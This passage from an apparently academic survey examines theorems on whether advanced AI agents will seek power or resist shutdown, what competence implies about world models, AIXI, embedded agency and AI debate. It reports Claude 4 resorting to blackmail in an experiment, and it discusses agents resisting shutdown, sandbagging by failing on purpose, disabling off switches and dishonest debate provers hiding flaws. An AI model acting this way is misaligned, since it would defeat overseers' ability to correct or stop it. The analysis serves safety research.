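A defender can answer that the modeller isn't free to divide outcomes at will, because the environment and the agent's way of representing it determine which states there are. If an agent really had billions of different ways to be shut down and could value each one differently, most reward functions would favour shutdown. This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but it means that a forecaster needs to know how the agent represents the world before counting anything, and that is hard to know about an agent that hasn't been built.

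Assuming ignorance of an agent's goal is also only a starting point, because we know something about how developers train agents. Suppose that, with probability q, training gives an agent a goal under which it accepts shutdown, and that otherwise its goal is random. If the agent has nine ways to stay on, and 90% of random goals favour avoiding shutdown, the chance that it avoids shutdown is 0.9 × (1 − q), or 4.5% when q is 0.95. Giving it a million ways to stay on would raise that chance only to about 5%. The theorems concern the 90% figure, but once the agent has a few alternatives to shutdown, its chance of avoiding shutdown depends almost entirely on q.

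Thorstad's evidence that q is high is not very strong either. Part of it is that language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. But a model that gives the right answer may not act on it. Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in the experiment described earlier, although it could presumably have explained why that is wrong. A 5% chance that an extremely capable agent resists shutdown would also be alarming, so a critic of the theorems has to do more than show that resistance is unlikely.

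The objection doesn't affect Tarsney's results in the first two rows of the table, because they don't depend on symmetry. If one option lets an agent bring about every lottery that another does, no expected utility maximiser of the kind Tarsney describes will strictly prefer the smaller range, however its goals came about. The symmetry assumption matters for the last two rows, where the larger range contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. But the first two rows apply to very few real choices, since most choices close off some possibilities. It's unclear whether they apply even to survival. An agent that has resisted a request to shut down can still choose to do nothing afterwards, but it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it complied. If it cares about that difference, resisting doesn't give it a larger range of outcomes to choose from.

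### Power over outcomes and power over people

An agent that wants to stay switched on may still not want to take power away from people. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and conjecture that optimal policies also tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the results about shutdown don't support this conjecture. They would help explain why people might be unable to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why an agent would try to do so.

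Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent reach a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law. A utility function can include such concerns, so the example is compatible with assuming that agents maximize expected utility. But a forecaster needs to know how much weight an agent gives these concerns, especially when gaining power would cause a catastrophe.

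According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower humanity. Disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep an option available also need not tend to make it as secure as possible. Gallow concludes more broadly that showing agents will seek power in a worrying sense requires further assumptions about what they want.

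The definition of power contributes to the gap. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so meek that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes something to compete for when agents want different things and won't give way. A theorem about an agent disempowering people would therefore need assumptions about what those people want and how they would respond to the agent.

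## Can competence replace rationality as the assumption?

Even if we can't predict what an agent will want, we may be confident that it will be good at its work, because developers are trying hard to make it so. Some recent theorems therefore assume only that the agent performs well on some set of tasks, regardless of how it reasons or what it prefers. This assumption is attractive because people already test performance, while current models only partly satisfy the axioms of rationality. It supports strong conclusions about what an agent must know, but much weaker ones about what it will do.

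*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's design or training, or on its preferences satisfying any axioms.

### Goals and failure rates

The agent acts in a Markov decision process without rewards. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can include several alternative sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two alternative sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3. Depth is the number of sub-goals in a sequence, regardless of how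 long they take.

The agent takes a goal and the history so far as input and picks an action. For every goal of depth n or less, the theorem assumes that

P(the agent achieves it) ≥ (1 − d) × P(the best possible agent achieves it),

where d is the failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. Researchers call this kind of assumption a regret bound, because regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. It doesn't penalise an agent for failing at something that no agent could do.

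Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of p whose error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.053 when n is 201. Deeper goals can compensate for a less reliable agent. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, so that d is 0.9, has the same bound of about 0.075 if it does so on all goals of depth up to 901.

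The bound is looser, relative to the probability being estimated, for rare events. If p is 0.001, n is 101 and d is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent in this sense and still badly misjudge the chance of a one-in-a-thousand accident. This is a serious limitation because safety often depends on such accidents.

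### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes opens, and we want to know how often it opens. We ask the robot to press a red or blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. It has to choose a button before it pushes the door, so a competent robot presses the one that gives it the better chance of success.

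We then repeat the question with larger values of k. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best possible robot presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A robot with a d of 0.1 must switch at the same point. One with a d of 0.4 could already press red when k is 2, because its 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%. The estimate would then be 2/10. With more pushes, the estimate has to be closer to the true proportion.

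A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because pressing the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two, reaching the door to push it and getting the required result. Asking such questions about every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The proof therefore requires the agent to be competent at only about n goals per combination, far fewer than all the goals of depth n.

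The credences that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent can be wildly wrong, whereas a robot that was badly wrong about the door would fail too often to meet the competence assumption. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be false, and the same questions then recover that model. This result works as a representation theorem for agents that plan imperfectly, and requires much less consistency than Savage's axioms do.

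In either version, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate component for predicting the world, or that it uses one to plan.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. They consider a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next state. Even if it achieves these goals as often as possible, its policy places no limit on any transition probability.

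A myopic agent needs to know only which action is best. If a robot pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing might work 2% of the time and pulling 1%. If both work with the same probability p, either choice is optimal, so the robot's choice can't rule out any value of p. Longer goals are informative because they make the agent compare different kinds of chances, such as the chance of many openings against the chance of few. Even a perfect score on one-step tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned these probabilities.

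### Agents that fail at some tasks

Real agents are likely to be excellent at some goals and hopeless at others. An agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has a d of 1 for the set as a whole, and the theorem then says nothing about it. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions and then planned for whatever goal they received. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of the questions still recovered fairly accurate models. The average errors were:

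| Steps of training data | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Greater depth soon stopped reducing the error, probably because most of what remained was in what the agents had learned. With 10,000 steps, an agent could try each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The experiment is good evidence that the questions can recover a model from behaviour alone, but since all these agents had a built-in model, it isn't evidence that agents without one learn one.

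*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that assumes only a limit on the agent's average failure rate over the test goals. The guarantee is weaker, and its bound on the average error stays above the average failure rate however deep the goals are. This makes sense, because an agent could fail at every goal involving one door, do well at everything else, and have a good average while knowing nothing about that door.

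Another response is to assess one transition at a time. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers non-optimal agents that always take the same action for the same goal and current state. It shows that for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which such an agent does worse. The paper therefore assumes competence only at goals that depend on a single transition. When p is 0.5, d is 0.1 and n is 101, its error bound is about 0.037, half the original. But its bound never falls below 0.031, whereas the original shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper. The procedure also needs the true value of p as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

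### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The original theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic and always knows which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and separately reduces the range of goals the agent must achieve.

A randomising agent might press red 70% of the time, so we have to look at which button it favours. If its goals involve m pushes, and so have depth 2m + 1, the error in the estimate is at most

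√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − d)/(1 − 2d)).

When p is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Depth of goals | Deterministic agent | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.079 |

To get roughly the original theorem's precision at depth 101, we must therefore assume competence at goals about twice as deep. The new theorem also requires d to be below one half. One of the two buttons always turns out to be right, so a robot that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin and succeed half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible robot succeeds. A deterministic agent can't hedge this way, so the original theorem works for any d below 1.

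The same bound holds even when the agent sees little or nothing of its surroundings. The goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Only the first choice, which button to press, requires any knowledge. But the goals refer to the true state of the world, not what the agent observes, so the agent may achieve one without realising it. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

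In the extension to agents with limited information, Nayebi studies tests that refer to observations, and notes that different hidden processes can then lead to identical behaviour. Good performance on these tests therefore doesn't show that the agent understands the hidden process, but it does mean that the agent's memory must distinguish between pasts that call for clearly different predictions. This result applies only to distinctions that the tests cover.

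Cifuentes's last change is to use simpler goals. Written out in full, a choice between at most k and more than k openings in 50 pushes lists all of the roughly one quadrillion possible sequences of results. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences, such as pressing red and having the door open on the next push, or pressing blue and having it stay shut for the next s pushes. If the door opens 30% of the time, it stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343 and four times in a row with probability 0.240. An optimal robot therefore presses blue when s is 3 and red when s is 4, and these two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

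As the goal depth n grows, this method's error bound shrinks in proportion to log n / n, eventually faster than the original 1/√n. However, Cifuentes proves this only for deterministic agents, and the constants are large. When d is 0.1, the bound at depth 601 is about 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the original theorem when p is 0.5. The new bound becomes smaller than the old one only at depths in the tens of thousands. For shallower goals, the new method lets us assume less about what the agent can do, but we don't learn more about what it knows.

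### What the environment has to be like

All these versions of the world-model theorem assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption fails if people or other AI systems learn from what the agent does and change how they respond.

The third assumption excludes anything irreversible, such as a broken vase, a death or the agent's own permanent shutdown. The power-seeking example with two rooms and a shutdown state violates it, because the agent can't leave shutdown. The proofs need this assumption because they have the agent try the same action repeatedly. If a robot's first fall off a cliff destroys it, we can't ask it to choose between falling at most three times in ten and falling more often.

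We might get around this by comparing a single irreversible event with repeatable ones. For example, we could ask the robot to choose between walking along the cliff once without falling and getting at least k heads in a long series of coin tosses. If its d on such choices were 0.1, the value of k at which it switched would give its chance of surviving the walk to within about 10%. Using more tosses wouldn't improve the estimate much. An agent could satisfy the existing theorems' assumptions about everything reversible and still be badly wrong about the events that matter most for safety.

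Competence can also be hard to check, because d compares the agent with the best possible one. When the best possible robot would succeed 99% of the time, a tester can count successes. But in the most informative questions about the door, the two buttons offer nearly equal chances, and even the best robot succeeds only about half the time. A tester who sees a robot succeed half the time can't tell whether it is choosing well without already knowing how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates in their experiment because they had generated the environment themselves.

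### Predicting a competent agent in a new setting

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far we can predict what an agent will do elsewhere from its behaviour in its training environment. The results require assuming more than competence. The agent is assumed to maximise expected utility according to a causal model, which also predicts what would happen if somebody intervened to change part of the world. The agent is also assumed to be grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment.

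Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of the patients have what we can call level 1. The AI then has to treat people who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly about the training data and disagree about the new patients:

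| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose the second treatment for the new patients, and an AI with the second model will choose the first. Neither AI's behavior in training could show which model it has.

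The data show how patients do at level 1 only for the 40% who were at that level without the drug. The first treatment works for half of them, or 20% of all patients, and the second works for all of them, or 40% of all patients. Either treatment might work for all or none of the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. At level 1, the first treatment could therefore work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and the second for anywhere from 40% to 100%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other's lowest. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

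Prediction is easier when the new setting resembles the old one. If 90% of the training patients had been at level 1, and the treatments had worked at that level for 30% and 80% of all patients, the ranges would be 30–40% and 80–90%, and the AI would certainly not choose the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact for changes that fix some variable at a known value. Whenever the test fails to rule out a decision, some model that fits all the data makes that decision at least as good as the alternative. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

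Some of the agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. For example, an observer might want to know whether an AI believes that its decision would have turned out equally well for a patient of another race. According to Bellot and colleagues, behaviour can never show that the AI thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is even close to fair.

They also show that the assumptions can be relaxed. If the agent's model of the training environment is only approximately right, or if the agent notices only large differences in expected utility, the observer can rule out fewer decisions. The assumption that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise is more important. If the medical AI maximises its own notion of health instead, the observer can draw conclusions about its choices only by assuming a link between that notion and the measured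 outcome, for instance that at least 90% of patients who count as healthy by the measurement also count as healthy by the AI's standard. Without any such link, the AI's behaviour in training gives no information about its choices in the new setting.

So competence hasn't made the other assumptions unnecessary. To work out what an agent will do, and not just what it knows, an observer still has to assume a decision rule and a goal.

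### Training against the wrong goal

Even if observers can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, developers might be able to train it so that pursuing the wrong goal would show up as poor performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies when this works. In one example, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does just as well in most mazes, like the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level.

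Training usually maximises such an agent's average reward over randomly chosen mazes. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1, that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and that training finds some policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well produce it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes after deployment, and the mouse can lose more than 0.5 in each of those by going to the corner, it can lose more than 0.45 on average.

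Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with minimax regret, which trains the agent to minimize its largest shortfall in any maze, measured against the best it could have done there. An adversary looks for the mazes with the largest shortfall, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase the shortfall by moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the largest shortfall within 0.01 of its minimum, the mouse's average shortfall after deployment is at most 0.01, whatever mixture of mazes it meets.

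The proof is short. The agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every maze, which makes its largest shortfall 0. A policy whose largest shortfall is within 0.01 of this falls short by at most 0.01 in each maze, and therefore on average. This is another competence assumption that covers every task in a set, and the conclusion is close to the assumption itself. Producing an agent that satisfies the assumption is still difficult.

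Developers need to be able to create mazes in training that would expose a wrong goal, though they don't need to know in advance which mazes those are or which wrong goal the agent might learn. They also need a reward that favours the right goal in those mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. The theorem also covers only deployment situations that the adversary could have produced. The guarantee doesn't apply if an agent behaves differently outside training and developers can't imitate deployment convincingly.

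Their experiments show how far current methods are from the ideal. They trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals required different behavior. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the three kinds, and about 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below it.

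The best method worked in every kind of maze even when only one training maze in 100,000 was informative. However, it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible reward in each maze, and developers won't have such a program for most real tasks. A more practical method estimates how far the agent falls short of that maximum by comparing its current reward with the best it has earned in that maze. In mazes where the agent had to collect keys and open chests, the informative mazes had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance and the method underestimated how badly the agent was doing. With this estimate, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

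### Competence without a known goal

The world-model theorems give the agent a goal each time, which avoids the question of what it wants. The agent is therefore easy to redirect by design, a stronger version of the retargetability that some power-seeking theorems assume. But a deployed system may not have a goal that anyone can read or change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the goal input and lets the agent see only its own history, so whatever it knows about its environment has to be in its memory. This is closer to how a deployed agent works, but the result is still about what the agent knows rather than what it wants.

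Competence in these theorems also requires willingness as well as ability, because the failure rate depends on what the agent does when given a goal, not on what it could have done. A robot that refuses to lock people in a room fails at that goal every time, however well it understands locks, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption for the full set of goals. Neither does an agent that hides an ability by failing on purpose. The theorem can still apply to smaller sets of goals, such as pushing a harmless door, but its most general form excludes many agents that developers would like to build.

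An agent's knowledge of its environment also doesn't depend on whether its goals are good. If cutting a wire disables an off switch 95% of the time, an agent that wants to protect the switch and one that wants to disable it both benefit from knowing this. A competence theorem can therefore support the claim that a capable agent would know how to resist its operators, at least in environments that meet the theorem's conditions, but not that it would want to.

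Testing the agent with more goals wouldn't necessarily help. Two equally competent agents could pursue every goal people give them during testing, even if one will keep doing so afterwards and the other will pursue something of its own. They can give the same answers to every question about the door, and we would then recover the same accurate model from both.

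## What must be assumed about how the agent is built?

Theorems about competence make no assumptions about how an agent works. Many other theorems assume, often implicitly, that the agent is separate from the world it acts on and can work out everything that follows from its beliefs. No real system meets either assumption, but one ideal agent meets both and shows how much the theorems depend on them.

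### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed this agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step k it sends an action a to its environment and gets back an observation o and a reward r. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment, and picks its next action by the rule

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The maximums are over AIXI's actions from now until the final step m, and the sums between them are over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last sum is over every program q that would produce the whole history in response to those actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

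Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen, one of 20 bits and one of 23 bits. The shorter one has eight times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is then 8/9 for going left and 10/9 for going right, so AIXI goes right.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none gets more reward on average over all computable environments when simpler ones count for more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that this is little more than AIXI's definition. A less obvious result is that, for any 20-bit program, AIXI assigns its sequence of observations at least about a millionth of the probability that the program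 assigns, however long the sequence gets. If that program keeps predicting well, AIXI must therefore come to predict nearly as well. This holds whatever the world is like, but the known results about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

The hypotheses include environments that change over time and irreversible events, both of which the world-model theorems exclude. But no computer can run AIXI, so results about its behavior describe only an agent that nobody can build, though the optimality result still gives an upper bound on every agent's performance. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text may approximate AIXI's method of prediction. If so, language models resemble AIXI in one respect, but that isn't enough for theorems about AIXI to apply to them.

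### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to wonder whether the game contains them. A robot, or a program running on a server, is part of the world it is trying to change. That undermines several assumptions at once:

| Assumption behind AIXI | An agent inside its world |
|---|---|
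| Actions and observations pass through fixed channels | The world may contain copies of the agent, or interfere with its hardware |
| The agent can store a full model of every possible world | The agent is smaller than the world, so no exact model fits inside it |
| The agent doesn't have to reason about itself | The agent can predict itself and change itself |
| The agent is a single, unchanging thing | The agent has parts, which can break or work against each other |

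Ordinary training may not teach an agent to cope with this. Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* gives the example of an action that crashes the computer running the training. The crash ends the training before any penalty arrives, so the agent never learns to avoid the action.

An agent that reasons about itself can run into a stranger problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. It searches at length for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

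Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this because it knows its own program. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that any system that can prove "if S is provable, S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

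The agent's logic is valid, but it compares its options by asking what would follow from an action it can prove it won't take. Using probabilities doesn't fix this by itself, because the expected utility of taking the $10 depends on probabilities conditional on taking it. If the agent is certain that it won't, each of those is 0 divided by 0.

Thornley's shutdown theorems could still apply to an agent with such beliefs, because the lotteries in the theorems represent what the agent thinks would follow each action. But the theorems would be much less useful to an observer. If the agent had convinced itself that leaving its button alone leads to disaster, it would tamper with the button, and nobody could predict this from its goals and the facts.

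Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice doesn't reliably solve the problem. It might think that it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case everything else would go badly too. It works better to have the agent sometimes act at random, so that it learns what the $10 is worth. But an action taken once by accident can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read their intentions. The applicant might benefit from a single unplanned theft, but the interviewer would not hire someone disposed to steal. Benson-Tilsen adds that exploring enough to correct false beliefs seems to conflict directly with never exploring dangerously.

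Several researchers have tried to modify AIXI so that it is part of its world. The simplest way is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that in a world where each observation copies the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions for which this version's predictions never converge to the right answer. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this in every deterministic computable world. The proof also lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose them itself, so the failure may never occur in practice.

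A more elaborate approach gives the agent additional hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to construct agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. Such an agent's predictions converge on the truth if the truth about that universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet when each agent is trying to predict the others, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents meet it. The agents still have unlimited computation, so the result removes only one of AIXI's two unrealistic assumptions.

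### Counting the steps

The other assumption also affects theorems unrelated to AIXI. Exact updating is intractable, which already cast doubt on the Off-Switch Game's guarantee. Even an agent with perfect information about the world may not have time to work out which option is best.

Proofs about AI debate rely on complexity theory, which models an agent's limited computation by limiting how many steps it can compute. In a debate, one AI system, the prover, defends an answer to a question too hard for a human to judge, and an opponent attacks it. They break the answer into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one a human can check. The first proof that honest debaters would win, from 2018, assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation.

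Without that assumption, a dishonest prover can hide a flaw. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime. But the prover divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no one knows a fast way to do that.

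*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and the prover has to identify an estimate that is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, hiding it gains the prover very little. The paper proves that a dishonest prover can't expect to profit, on average over many questions, against an opponent with somewhat more computation. It also proves that an honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller question its argument raises and the argument is stable.

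An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion is true if most published papers support it. If two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, ρ is 50, because a mistake about any one of the 50 would reverse the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem.

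"Somewhat more computation" can also mean a lot more, because the bound on the opponent's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims the prover splits each claim into. This factor is 128 when q is 2 and more than 10 billion when q is 10.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for the same kind of problem. Their opponent may either show that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or pick a smaller claim to dispute. Suppose the prover splits each claim into 99 smaller ones, three times over, and always says that two-thirds of them are true and that the majority decides the larger claim. A full check would cover 970,299 claims. But if the original answer is false, at least a quarter of the claims that the prover calls true at each stage must be false, so an opponent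 who picks among them at random at each stage ends up at a false one at least 1 time in 64. About 300 debates would expose the prover more than 99% of the time. The argument about prime factors would lose under these rules, because a single bad range overturns it.

In this version, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does, and the guarantee covers each individual question. It also holds for problems of any given size, with known computational requirements. Real AI systems could plausibly meet its limits on computation, which are relative to the debaters' own abilities. It is less clear that training would produce debaters that play this well, or that important questions have stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no other set of rules can do much better without assumptions about how human judgement works.

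Counting steps may also model the wrong limitation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in learning facts that people haven't. If so, a theorem about a judge with too little time might not help when the judge's problem is missing knowledge.

### Learning to choose with limited time

The debate proofs don't specify what an agent should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses this by treating an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market. It requires that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no quick method predicts the distant binary digits of π better than chance, an agent that meets this requirement will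 eventually give 0 and 1 a probability of about a half each for those digits.

A computer program can satisfy this requirement, whereas none can satisfy AIXI's definition, but the theory doesn't show how soon the program's probabilities become accurate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper bounds on what such a reasoner can do. The theory also covers only beliefs. An agent that uses these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility has the same problem as in the choice between the $5 and the $10, because it needs probabilities for what would follow actions it doesn't take.

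*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward.

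The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of its predictions in those tests grows without limit.

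Suppose such an agent repeatedly chooses between the two bills, where the $10 counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5. If it always took the $5, it couldn't keep estimating more than 0.5. If a hypothesis recommended the $10 and promised 1, its promise would then exceed the agent's estimate every time, so the agent would have to try the $10. Each trial gives the promised reward, and without a shortfall the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent must therefore end up estimating 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the $10 almost always.

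The same argument shows that if some option always gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and a quick program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a computer can run such an agent, though the agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. AIXI has a similar limitation, since it can't be one of its own hypotheses.

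These guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could choose badly a billion times and still meet both requirements, so no finite series of tests could show that an agent fails them. The agent also aims only for the best reward in the current decision, and its rewards can't fall below 0, so the theory isn't suited to fatal mistakes. The agent also has to keep learning for ever. A language model with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets) and no lasting memory can't do this, although the whole process of deploying models, collecting data and training new ones might come closer.

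Bounded optimality, an older idea that Russell and Subramanian developed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), gives a guarantee about an agent's performance from its first decision onwards. A program is boundedly optimal if it does best among all the programs that a given machine could run. But Oesterheld and colleagues observe that such programs are generally hard to design, and that under this definition the designer has to do the difficult reasoning instead of the agent.

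### Goal-directed behaviour without a maximiser

Limited computation is also a reason to doubt that advanced systems will list their options and calculate the expected utility of each. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano thinks even superintelligent systems are unlikely to do this, since they may, for example, also have to decide how to think. Their behaviour as a whole might look goal-directed but come from a mixture of heuristics and goal-directed parts. Christiano allows that maximising expected utility could turn out to be a useful principle for organising such a system. Clifton (2020) says in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that some systems, such as those produced by evolutionary training, may run on networks of heuristics that are hard to capture with a utility function.

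A warehouse robot might recharge when its battery is low, stop when a person is close, and use a planner to find the quickest route to the next shelf. In ordinary work it might choose exactly as if it were maximising deliveries. An observer who took this as its utility function and applied Thornley's First Theorem would predict that the robot will try to stop people from pressing its off switch. But the robot has no rule about switches and its planner only compares routes, so it does nothing to stop them. The same planner might route the robot around a barrier that people had put up to stop it, even though nothing in the robot represents staying on as a goal.

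A representation theorem could in principle cover this robot, because it requires only choices and no internal calculation. But the robot's choices would have to fit the same utility function in situations its designers never considered, and there is little reason to expect that from a collection of heuristics. This problem affects the debate theorems less, because they concern how well the debaters play, not how they decide.

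### When nobody knows what the agent can do

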